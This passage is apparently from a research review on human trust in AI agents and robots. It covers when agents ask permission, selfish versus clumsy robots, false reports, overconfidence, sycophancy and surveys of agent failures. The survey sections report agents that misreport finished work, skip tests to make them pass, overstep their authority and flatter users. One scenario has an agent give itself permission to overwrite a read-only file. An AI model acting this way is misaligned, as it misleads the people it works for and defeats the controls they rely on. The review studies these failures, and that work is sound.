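Operators may also complain about an agent that asks about everything to avoid damaging trust with unapproved actions. Woods and Sarter report that pilots' complaints included "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." They add that dealing with a machine tends to be most burdensome when people have the least capacity for it, because an emergency gives them more to monitor, decide and discuss all at once.

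Pochampally and colleagues cite a principle that Horvitz proposed in 1999, by which an agent should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user. In its simplest form, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the operator would have said no, *L* is the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds of the operator's time, and the operator would object to one in 20 of the agent's ideas. If the agent wants to photograph a slope again and an unwanted flight wastes one minute, the expected loss is three seconds, so it should not ask. If it wants to cross the ridge and a mistake there would set the search back by an hour, the expected loss is three minutes, and it should.

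The OpenClaw students' preferences roughly follow this pattern. They wanted the agent to ask before sending an email, but for the other tasks their average wish to be asked ranged from 2.40 to 2.85 out of 5. Their reaction to the email also suggests that *L* should include lost trust. An agent that counts only wasted time will set *L* to zero whenever it expects the operator to like the result, so it will ask too rarely.

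The rule works badly in an emergency. If the operator is talking a stretcher party down a cliff, an interruption might do as much harm as a five-minute delay, so the agent would cross the ridge without asking at the worst possible time. The operator and agent can avoid this by agreeing beforehand, for example, that the agent may search any slope in any order but must never cross the ridge without the operator's approval. Pochampally and colleagues propose such settings for each type of action, but warn that if there are too many, people may allow everything or forbid everything. Replit has a simpler Plan mode, in which the agent sets out its intended changes and waits for approval before touching any files.

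Keeping operators informed can demand less of them than asking for permission, because an update needs no answer. On the military mission, people whose robot gave spoken updates reported no heavier workload than those with the silent robot, and counted the possible bombs just as well. One of Kroon's participants felt no need for full control as long as the robots kept saying what they were doing. Such updates may be enough for actions the operator can still reverse, but an operator who is told that an email has been sent can no longer stop it.

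Asking questions can even make an agent seem unresponsive. When Kroon's participants missed a question in the chat or pressed the wrong button to answer it, the robot stood still and waited. Some complained that they had heard nothing from it for a long time, and one said it felt as if control could be taken away at any moment, because the robot might stop asking questions.

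## Self-interested choices, false reports and unwarranted confidence

Suppose two search agents each leave a gully unsearched. One misread its map, and the other skipped the gully because its makers reward it for finishing quickly. The result is the same, but an operator who learns the reasons may judge the two agents very differently. Several experiments have tried to isolate that difference by having a robot cause people the same loss through either poor skill or a self-interested choice, with conflicting results.

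### What one lie reveals

The usual argument that dishonesty should do more damage than incompetence comes from research on how people judge each other. Skowronski and Carlston (1987), in *Social Judgment and Social Memory*, proposed that people give most weight to behaviour that separates one type of person from another. Skilled people sometimes fail, but unskilled people rarely achieve an outstanding success, so such a success is stronger evidence about skill than a failure is. A lie, however, is stronger evidence about honesty than a true statement, because dishonest people tell the truth most of the time and people expect an honest person hardly ever to lie.

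An example with invented figures shows how much harder it can be to recover from a false report than from a miss. Suppose a good searcher misses 20 per cent of test dummies and a poor one misses 40 per cent. Suppose also that an honest searcher files a false report on one area in 100 and a dishonest one on 30 in 100. The operator starts out thinking the searcher is equally likely to be good or poor, and equally likely to be honest or dishonest. One miss raises the probability that the searcher is poor to 67 per cent, and three finds in a row bring it back below 50 per cent. One false report raises the probability that the searcher is dishonest to 97 per cent, and it takes ten true reports, each of which the operator has to check, to bring that back below 50 per cent.

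This reasoning assumes that the behaviour reflects a stable character. A software agent might report an unsearched gully as clear because a flight log failed to load, and an update might fix the problem overnight. An operator who sees the false report as this kind of fault has no reason to treat it differently from a miss.

### A selfish robot and a clumsy one

In the search game by Rezaei Khavas and colleagues, the robot lowers the team's score either by mistake or for its own gain. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes an online version in which about 100 people played ten rounds. Players had to accept or discard the robot's score before they learned which targets it had picked. *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral-trust?* (Rezaei Khavas, Kotturu and colleagues, 2024) reported that selfish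 behaviour damaged trust more than poor performance with the same consequences.

*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, reports a repeat of part of this group's work, with detailed figures. Each player searched a maze for gold coins in seven 30-second rounds, while a robot called Pepper searched another part of the maze out of sight. After each round, the player and the robot each chose whether to put their coins towards a team score or keep them. The team scored only if both had found coins and both shared them.

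For three rounds, the robot found coins and shared them. In the other four, the unsuccessful robot shared a score of zero, while the selfish robot found plenty of coins and kept them. Players who shared got nothing in either case, and players who kept their coins added them to their own score. The table compares players who received no apology or excuse from the robot, 23 with the unsuccessful robot and 28 with the selfish one. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

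| | Robot found no coins | Robot kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust after the game | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Competence | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Ethics | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Honesty, last round | 5.14 | 2.54 |
| Willingness to work with the robot again | 4.00 | 2.62 |
| Players who kept their own coins, last round | 22% | 61% |

Overall trust was almost the same for both robots, because the selfish robot scored higher on competence and lower on ethics, and the two differences largely cancelled out. But players were nearly three times as likely to stop sharing with the selfish robot.

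Nagy reports no significant difference in sharing between these two groups. But the test compared seven percentages from each group, and four of the seven came from decisions players made before they had seen the robot do anything wrong. Comparing the players directly in the last round, 17 of 28 against five of 23, gives a gap that chance would produce only about one time in 100. Across all 217 players in the thesis, including those whose robot apologised or made excuses, selfishness significantly reduced sharing.

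By round 5, when players had seen the robot fail or keep its coins only once, 39 per cent had stopped sharing with the selfish robot and 17 per cent with the unsuccessful one. This is probably because players expected the selfish robot to keep any coins it found later, since it had promised to work as a team and then kept four coins. The unsuccessful robot may have searched an empty corner, so it might still find coins in the next round.

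However, people did not fully separate the selfish robot's character from its performance. They rated its performance lower in the first selfish round, although it had found more coins than before. By the last round, they rated the two robots' performance almost equally (3.88 for the selfish robot and 3.91 for the other). People playing for a team score may well count a teammate's coins as performance only if the team gets them.

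*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a journal article on an experiment with the same design, also concludes that selfish behaviour does more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again.

### The Air Force studies

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used a different game and reached a different conclusion. The player acts as a banker who lends real money to a "runner", a person or robot that collects boxes in a virtual maze. The runner promises a return, and the banker watches the run from above. The runner then decides how much to send back, and the banker never learns how much the runner earned. In fact, the researchers had recorded all the runs beforehand.

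The runner behaves well in the first two rounds, lets the banker down in the third and fourth, and behaves well again in the fifth. It fails in one of three ways:

- In the ability version, it bumps into buildings and wanders into places without boxes.
- In the integrity version, it collects as many boxes as before but sends back less than it promised.
- In the benevolence version, it mostly collects red boxes, which earn money that only the runner can keep.

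The banker loses the same share of the loan in every version.

Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, summarises four studies with this game and describes ability violations as "much stronger" than the other two kinds. The clearest support comes from the second study, an online experiment in which the runner's clumsiness lowered the amount people lent and every rating of trustworthiness more than its selfishness or broken promises did. But all the players in that study believed their partner was human. Alarcon wanted to check that the three kinds of failure worked as intended before trying them with robots.

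The third study compared human and robot runners in person. Ratings of overall trustworthiness fell further for the robot than for the human when the runner was clumsy or collected boxes for itself. Broken promises lowered the ratings equally for both. People lent less money in every version, and the type of failure made no difference to how much they lent.

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports an in-person experiment with 44 people, some of whom may also have taken part in the third study. Half-way through the game, ratings of the runner's ability fell most when it had run badly, as one would expect. The type of wrongdoing made little difference to how far the loans and the ratings of its benevolence and integrity fell. Bumping into buildings therefore made the runner seem less honest and less caring, to about the same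 extent as breaking a promise did.

The experiment divided people by three kinds of failure and two kinds of partner, which left only about seven in each group. Alarcon and colleagues warn that it was too small, and it could easily have missed a real difference between clumsiness and selfishness. Together, these studies give good evidence that skill matters a great deal in this game, but only weak evidence that robots lose more trust through clumsiness than through betrayal.

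### Why the results conflict

Alarcon and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that people do not think a machine can betray them. They add that players may have found it odd for a robot to keep money it cannot use. Their data give tentative support to the first explanation. People rated the human's integrity lower than the robot's after a broken promise, and the robot's lower than the human's after a clumsy run, although this pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

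*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* reports a similar pattern in people's feelings. Failures of ability reduced positive feelings more when the teammate was a robot, while selfishness and broken promises reduced them more when the teammate was human. But this difference between robots and humans cannot be the main reason for the conflict, because failures of ability also did the most damage in the online study where everyone thought the runner was human.

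The visibility of the failures probably explains more. Bankers could watch the clumsy runner bump into buildings, but they could only infer a broken promise from a small payment. Since the rules allowed the runner to change the level of risk secretly, bankers could reasonably put a small payment down to bad luck. In the version with red boxes, players had to remember what the colours meant. Alarcon suspected that some online players had forgotten and added a reminder for later studies. In the coin game, by contrast, players saw on a screen after every round that the robot had kept its coins, but they couldn't watch it search, so the only visible sign of poor searching was a zero.

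The Air Force researchers therefore compared an obvious blunder with a betrayal that was open to doubt, whereas Nagy compared an obvious betrayal with a failure that might have been bad luck. Making the losses equal in money or points does not make the two failures equally strong evidence about the robot. Someone who saw a drone fly into a cliff might reasonably lose more trust in it than someone who only suspected that its maker had shortened the route to save money.

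The choice of measure also matters, since the conclusion from the coin game depends on whether one looks at overall trust, honesty or sharing. The Air Force studies also found that ratings and behaviour diverged. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated humans and robots differently on all three grounds of trust but behaved no differently towards them. Lending does not distinguish well between these grounds, because a banker who expects to lose half the loan has the same reason to lend less whether the runner is clumsy or greedy.

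No experiment has yet varied the visibility of both kinds of failure within one game, which would be the most direct test. The evidence so far suggests that when people can clearly see that a robot chose its own gain over theirs, they think it less honest and become less willing to share with it, even if they think it more capable.

### Harm by error and harm by choice

An agent that causes harm on purpose will more often do so to pursue another part of its task than to gain coins. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), by Kox, who also led the study of the robot that left its agreed route, Hennekens and colleagues, examined such a case. In it, 44 students walked through two simulated military missions behind a partner who could detect explosives. Half followed a four-legged robot and half followed a human soldier. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres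 ahead. It was meant to startle the students but did no damage.

In one mission, the partner then said it had given the student the wrong advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner on a five-point scale before the explosion, just after it, and after the explanation.

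| Ground of trust | Explanation | Before the explosion | Just after it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before they heard any explanation, students saw the explosion mainly as a failure of skill. Learning that it was an error almost completely restored their belief in the partner's benevolence and integrity. When they learned instead that it was a choice, their belief in its benevolence fell further and their belief in its integrity did not change. The partner had put speed ahead of their safety for the sake of the mission and gained nothing for itself, so people can see a benevolence violation even where there is no selfishness.

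Ratings of the partner's ability rose about as much when it admitted to a weak sensor as when it said it had acted deliberately, though in both cases they stayed well below their starting level. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to do little to raise them. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect".

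The two explanations differed in more than the cause of the explosion. The partner that made an error said "I failed", which is close to an apology, while the partner that made a choice defended its decision. Some of the recovery in trust may therefore come from the admission. Every mission also included an explanation, so the study cannot show how far trust would have recovered without one as the walk continued with no further explosions. The difference between the explanations' effects on trust is better supported, because the same students heard both and the researchers varied the order.

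Students reacted similarly to the human and the robot. This is further evidence against the idea that people excuse machines from moral judgement, although both partners were figures in a computer game and gave their explanations in recorded messages. Students also liked the partner less when it had chosen to take the risk. However, their willingness to take it on another mission averaged 2.5 out of 5 after a choice and 3.0 after an error, which was not a significant difference. With 44 students, a difference of that size could be real or due to chance.

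The result is a problem for designers, because an agent that truthfully explains a risky decision may lose more trust than one that blames a faulty sensor. If the operator in the search learns that the agent skipped a gully to save battery for a larger area, they may conclude that it has the wrong priorities. But they can then tell it which risks to take, whereas a false report would lead them to check a working sensor.

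### False reports

An agent that falsely claims to have done some work also keeps the operator from finding out that the work is missing. If a drone skips a gully but reports it clear, the operator will send the ground party elsewhere, though they could have sent it to the gully had they known. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, users complain of agents claiming work they had not done. Such a claim need not be intended to deceive, because a language model can produce a fluent account of finishing a task it did not finish, but operators may still take it as a lie.

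In a few of the groups in Nagy's experiment, the robot kept its coins and then falsely denied it. It told players, for example, "I did contribute to the team score! Something else must have gone wrong." The screen had just shown them that this was untrue. Moral trust averaged 2.45 out of 7 among the 14 people who heard such denials and 3.09 among the 28 whose selfish robot said nothing. Willingness to work with the robot again was slightly higher among those who heard denials, at 3.07 compared with 2.62. Neither difference was statistically significant.

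Lying may damage trust more than it did in this game. These players already knew that the robot had taken their points, so they had little moral trust left to lose. Lies also usually do their harm before anyone notices them, and nobody in this game was fooled. A stronger test would let people rely on a false report for several rounds and then reveal that it was false.

Across both kinds of failure, robots that apologised after each bad round and then repeated the behaviour received lower honesty ratings than robots that stayed silent (2.77 compared with 3.99). Some of the apologies mentioned a promise the robot had broken, which it then broke again. An agent that says it has corrected a fault when it hasn't may also seem less honest.

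The purpose of a lie also affects how people judge it. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues asked 498 people about three invented cases. People disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor, and less of a shop robot that pretended to feel pain. They were most accepting of a care robot that lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease about her dead husband to spare her feelings. The researchers asked about approval, not trust, and someone might approve of the care robot's kindness but still hesitate to believe what it told them about their own health.

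### Unwarranted confidence

An agent can also mislead an operator about how likely it is to be right. Suppose it clears 100 areas and is wrong about ten of them. If it marks 20 areas as doubtful and eight of its errors are among those, a ground party can correct the eight by rechecking only the 20. If it makes the same ten errors but says it is certain about all 100 areas, the party can't tell which to recheck, and 20 chosen at random would include only two of the errors on average.

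*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how misleading confidence affects trust. People saw an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, then bet on whether the answer was correct. A few answers with misleading confidence reduced people's trust, which recovered very slowly, and made them do worse at the game. Harm occurred both when the system was confident but wrong and when it was hesitant but right, though it took a different form in each case, so an agent that hedges everything to avoid blame will still have this problem.

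The loss may last partly because the operator learns from a confident error both that the agent was wrong about the gully and that "certain" does not mean much when the agent says it. The operator then doubts all the agent's other certain verdicts, including many correct ones. If the agent had marked its verdict as doubtful, the error might even have strengthened the operator's belief that its warnings are worth heeding.

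People can only react this way if they find out that the answer was wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read language models' standard explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more likely to be right. Unwarranted confidence therefore tends to raise trust until people discover a mistake.

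Admitting uncertainty can reduce trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they gave more correct answers. The loss of trust was useful because it led people to question answers they had reason to doubt. A company that judged its agent only by users' trust ratings would have removed these expressions of doubt.

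### Flattery

An agent that praises its operator or agrees with whatever the operator believes also gives a kind of false report. Researchers call this sycophancy in language models. Its effect on trust depends a good deal on whether people can tell that the agreement is unearned.

Flattery can raise trust when the subject is the user's own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. People who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

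Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found the reverse with factual questions. One group used a version of ChatGPT that Carro had instructed to be sycophantic, and another used the standard version. After some compulsory use, participants could choose whether to continue using it. Those with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and relied on it less. People can look up the answers to factual questions, but someone who is told that they behaved well in a quarrel can't easily discover that the model would have told the other person the same.

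An agent's friendliness can also affect how agreeing with users changes their trust in it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment with 224 people that varied how friendly a conversational agent was and whether it shifted its views towards the user's. Shifting lowered trust in the friendly agent, because people found it less authentic, but raised trust in the less friendly one, which seemed more genuine when it did so.

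A search operator who is sure that a missing hiker went north may therefore be most easily misled by a terse, businesslike agent that agrees. The agreement will feel like independent confirmation, and the operator may give the agent the whole northern side to search. If the hiker turns up in the south, the operator may blame a shared bad guess and trust the agent as much as before.

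## Which behaviours most discourage further delegation

Most experiments on trust violations compare two or three behaviours, and each experiment uses its own scale. A one-point loss of trust in a coin game can't be directly compared with a one-point loss in a firefighting game. This makes it hard to tell whether an operator would sooner stop delegating to a search agent that crosses the ridge without being asked or to one that falsely reports a gully as searched. In 2026, Mittal and colleagues came closer to a common scale by asking people who already delegate to AI agents to rate 23 kinds of failure using the same questions.

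### Sorting the complaints

The researchers first collected 120 Reddit posts that described a failure, 15 from each of eight communities, and listed the kinds of failure they found. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds the list had missed, and the researchers accepted six additions. They then used a language model to apply the list to all 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026. It found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. When checked against human judgement, its labels were nearly always right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

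| Group of failures | Example | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | After half an hour of work, the agent has edited nothing | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, it rewrites much of the project | 26.8% |
| Misreporting | It says it has updated three files that it left unchanged | 17.3% |
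| Misjudging its authority | It publishes code that the user has not reviewed | 15.7% |
| Social failings | It reverses a well-supported answer because the user sounds doubtful | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | It inserts a stranger's address into the text of a user's contract | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Asked to make failing tests pass, it has the tests skipped | 1.9% |

Records of real work give a similar order where the categories overlap. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38 per cent of these episodes, misreported its work in 23 per cent and gone beyond the request in 10 per cent. The researchers had no category for wasted time or money, the largest category on Reddit, but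 they included faulty code, which Mittal and colleagues excluded because they considered it a matter of capability.

The two sources show opposite trends. Departures from instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the Reddit failures over the 18 months, while broken constraints made up a growing share of the episodes in the coding sessions. A share can grow just because other failures become rarer, so neither trend shows how often a typical user's agent ignores an instruction. Both sources also leave out failures that nobody noticed or bothered to mention.

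### What people remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents daily and nearly half of whom worked in software engineering. The researchers first asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of a kind the study covers, and their accounts included 14 of the study's 23 kinds of failure.

After reading descriptions, people recognised far more failures than they had recalled, and each of the 23 kinds was reported by at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive praise or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 kinds, how often people said they had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often they had recalled it or to the number of Reddit complaints about it. A company that only asks customers what went wrong could therefore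 miss some of the most common failures. However, people shown a description may stretch a vague memory to fit it, although the survey did ask them to describe their latest case.

### The strongest deterrent

Each participant then saw five kinds of failure, each with a name, a definition and a scenario of about 150 words based on real posts. They rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again.

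Bypassing a safety or security control significantly reduced people's willingness to delegate again. Willingness averaged 2.14 on a scale where 2 meant "slightly unlikely" and 3 meant neither likely nor unlikely, about 0.9 points below the average for the other kinds of behaviour. The difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for comparing 23 kinds. On average, even a bypass left people leaning against delegation rather than ruling it out.

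In one scenario, an agent had permission to change files in a single folder. The user told it that a settings file elsewhere was read-only and asked it only to propose a change. The agent agreed, then gave itself permission to edit the file and overwrote it. In the search, the equivalent would be an agent that removes the operator's block on the airspace over the ridge in the drone software. This is worse than crossing a ridge that nobody had mentioned, because the operator relies on blocks to delegate without watching every flight. If the agent can remove them, adding more won't help much.

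However, besides the bypass, the agent in the scenario disobeyed an instruction and went back on its word, and participants may have reacted to either of these. They had also just read the name "security circumvention", which sounds alarming on its own. With 17 raters, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would move a simple average by almost a quarter of a point.

People also considered the bypass the most serious failure (4.24), followed by exposing private information (4.14). They were much less troubled by an agent that stopped too early (2.35) or asked for permission it didn't need (1.93). The least serious was misreporting which tools it had (1.83), for example by saying it could not book a meeting and then booking one. Misreporting completed work belongs to the same group in the table, but people judged it serious and hard to notice, so a failure's group does not reliably show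 how much it matters.

How serious people think a failure is also doesn't fully predict whether they will delegate again. The kind of failure more clearly affected how serious people thought it was than how willing they were to delegate. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond a requested fix, discarded all its changes and did the fix by hand, but still called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

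Mittal and colleagues excluded plain lack of skill, so their ratings can't show whether bypassing a control discourages people more than incompetent work does. An operator might prefer an agent that sometimes oversteps to one that rarely finds anybody.

### Serious failures are hard to notice

People tended to rate failures as more serious when they thought them harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one order was the exact reverse of the other. The failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing controls, misreporting work, taking a major step without asking, and giving too much authority to other agents.

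Where a failure happens probably explains much of this. Flattery appears in the reply, where the user is already looking, and is easy to ignore. A changed permission may appear only in a log that nobody reads, so the agent can keep acting on it for hours. Participants also answered both questions about the same failure, either one they had experienced or the one in the scenario, so some may have rated it as more serious because it seemed hard to catch.

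*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that people often miss flaws in a coding agent's work. In its experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a flaw that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

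Reading more of what an agent did doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps. Plans can also mislead people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Someone who approves a plan on that basis has little reason to check whether the agent departs from it.

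Many people rely on the agent's own report, which is often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In one case, an agent said that its change would ensure a database had the tables it needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code had discarded every instruction for creating a table. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, the user sent another 4.3 messages on average to sort it out. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions.

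An operator's trust may therefore hold steady, or even rise, while an agent is failing badly, and then fall suddenly. Guo and Yang's running tally of good and bad experiences can illustrate this. Suppose the good experiences have a total weight of 8 and the bad ones 2, so trust is 0.80, and a failure counts three times as much as a success. The agent then skips five gullies and reports each of them clear.

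| | Trust after each of the five reports | Trust once the operator knows about all five |
|---|---|---|
| The operator catches each false report at once | 0.62, 0.50, 0.42, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The operator believes all five | 0.82, 0.83, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 | 0.32 |

The second row assumes that the operator later counts the five apparent successes as failures, which the published model does not allow for. Trust ends at the same level in both cases. But the operator who believed the reports kept delegating with growing trust while the gullies went unsearched, and then that trust fell 55 points on a 100-point scale all at once.

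### Failures lived through and failures imagined

Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious, and were more willing to delegate again, than those who had not. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who had not but could imagine it, and 64 from people who did not think it would happen in their work. Those who could only imagine it rated it 0.60 points more serious than those who had experienced it, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points lower. The gaps were slightly larger for those who did not think it would happen in their work.

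Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risky choices, which found that people can give more weight to a risk when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. Experience may also teach people how hard a mistake is to fix. Someone whose agent has overwritten a file may know that restoring it takes a minute, while someone who only imagines this may picture losing a week's work.

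Just reading about a failure can lower trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how their trust had responded to hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Trust had not changed for 49 per cent and had fallen significantly for 31 per cent. A few of those whose trust fell had not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost trust while reading the survey's example.

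But the gap in the ratings may have a simpler cause, because the two groups rated different events. People who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent incident, while the others rated the scenario. In one scenario about departing from a plan, the agent erased every record in a live database. Someone whose own agent had once skipped a test would give a lower rating. People can also report only the failures they noticed, and these may be the less harmful ones.

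The people most put off by a failure may have stopped using agents, and the study would have missed them because it recruited current users. Participants' average frequency of use was 4.73 on a scale where 5 meant many times a day. Suppose 100 people suffer the same failure. Thirty give up agents and would have rated their willingness to delegate at 1, while the other 70 carry on and rate it at 3.5. A survey of current users would find an average of 3.5, but the average for everyone affected is 2.75. Departures on that scale could hide most of a 0.87-point gap. The researchers' statistical model adjusted for some participants being more lenient than others, but it could not account for people who never took part. To settle this, a study would have to follow users from before their first bad failure and keep surveying those who quit.

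People may also get used to errors. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes an experiment with a robot that helps to bathe people. Ratings of the robot fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to their starting level even though the errors continued. The researchers could not explain why. If the same happens with AI agents, willingness to delegate after several failures may reflect habit more than a sound judgement that the failures are manageable.

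People can become less keen to use AI after working with it. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) followed four developers through a day of work with a coding agent. Their desire to use AI dropped from 4.5 to 3.75, but they kept delegating to the agent, even for changes as small as adding a comma. Because the study covered only four people at a company event, it shows only that disappointment and continued use can occur together.

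Experience also affects the ranking of failures, because people had to imagine some kinds far more often than others. Only five of the 17 people who rated the bypassed control had experienced one, compared with about half for the other kinds. Imagined failures lowered willingness by roughly 0.9 points more than experienced ones, so this difference would account for only about 0.2 of the bypass's 0.9-point gap.

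### What users change afterwards

Participants also described what they had done differently after a failure, or would do. Among those with first-hand experience, the most common remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36 per cent of their suggestions). People tended to change permissions when an agent overstepped or misjudged its authority, and to check the work by hand when it misreported or gamed the goal.

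These remedies affect delegation differently. An operator who closes the ridge to the drones can still let the agent search everywhere else unsupervised. But an operator who has to recheck every gully the agent clears saves hardly any time by delegating, even if the agent keeps full authority to fly. Closing the ridge works only if the agent respects the closure, which may be another reason people are so reluctant to delegate after an agent bypasses a control.

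People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one preferred new instructions and more checking. Mittal and colleagues call the second group more pragmatic, but that group's remedies are not necessarily safer, because an agent that has ignored one instruction may ignore the next.

A larger survey also casts doubt on whether knowing about failures makes people careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.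 However, knowing of an incident is not the same as suffering one, and developers who approve actions freely may have more incidents to know about.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for limits on the agent, a clearer view of its work or a way to undo it. Of the developers surveyed, 38 per cent chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Minor failures can therefore reduce delegation if they happen often enough.

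### How the ranking compares with experiments

In several experiments, overstepping and concealment did particular harm. Pochampally and colleagues, cited by Mittal and colleagues, found that users often feel regret when an agent oversteps the authority they meant to give it, even if they rate the result as successful. In Nagy's coin game, players were less willing to share with a robot that kept its coins than with one that found none. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people judged the same robot failure as more severe when the robot seemed unaware of it or did not correct it. This fits the high ratings for misreported work.

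Tang and colleagues recorded how developers resolved problems in the coding sessions when the conversation showed it. When the agent had gone beyond the request, developers reverted the work or finished it themselves in 13 per cent of these cases, the highest rate for any kind of failure, compared with 6 per cent overall. This could be a sign that they were less willing to delegate, but the researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that clicking "undo" takes less effort than explaining to an agent what to put back.

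Other experiments fit the ranking less well. Survey participants were fairly relaxed about agents that stopped early, but when the robot in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game refused to help, trust roughly halved. The players needed help at that moment, whereas a user with half-finished code can usually ask again. In the US Air Force games, clumsiness, which the survey did not cover, did at least as much damage as selfishness or broken promises.

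An experiment on robot errors also produced a ranking that looks odd beside the survey's. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (complete confidence in the coin) to 5 (complete confidence in the robot).

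| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Moved to the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug instead | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin instead | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin instead | +0.19 |

The last failure did not lower people's bets on the robot's next attempt, although the owner of the flask would probably think it the worst of the five. One reason is that 42 per cent of the people who saw it thought the robot had succeeded. Another is that these bets mainly measure belief in the robot's skill, and a robot that smoothly throws away the wrong object has shown that it can grip things. The differences between the five failures fell just short of significance after Violette and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, so the exact order is uncertain. Their result still fits the survey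 in one respect, since people who do not recognise a failure have no reason to withhold the next task.

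## How earlier impressions affect later delegation

Two operators can watch a search agent miss the same red jacket and make different decisions about the next day's search because they started with different beliefs. One may have read that the agent was nearly perfect, while the other may have seen it fail on its first day or given up on a different agent the year before. Carry-over is the effect of beliefs formed in one task, or about one system, on decisions in the next. It can begin before an operator has used an agent, and it can spread from one operator to another.

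### Expectations before use

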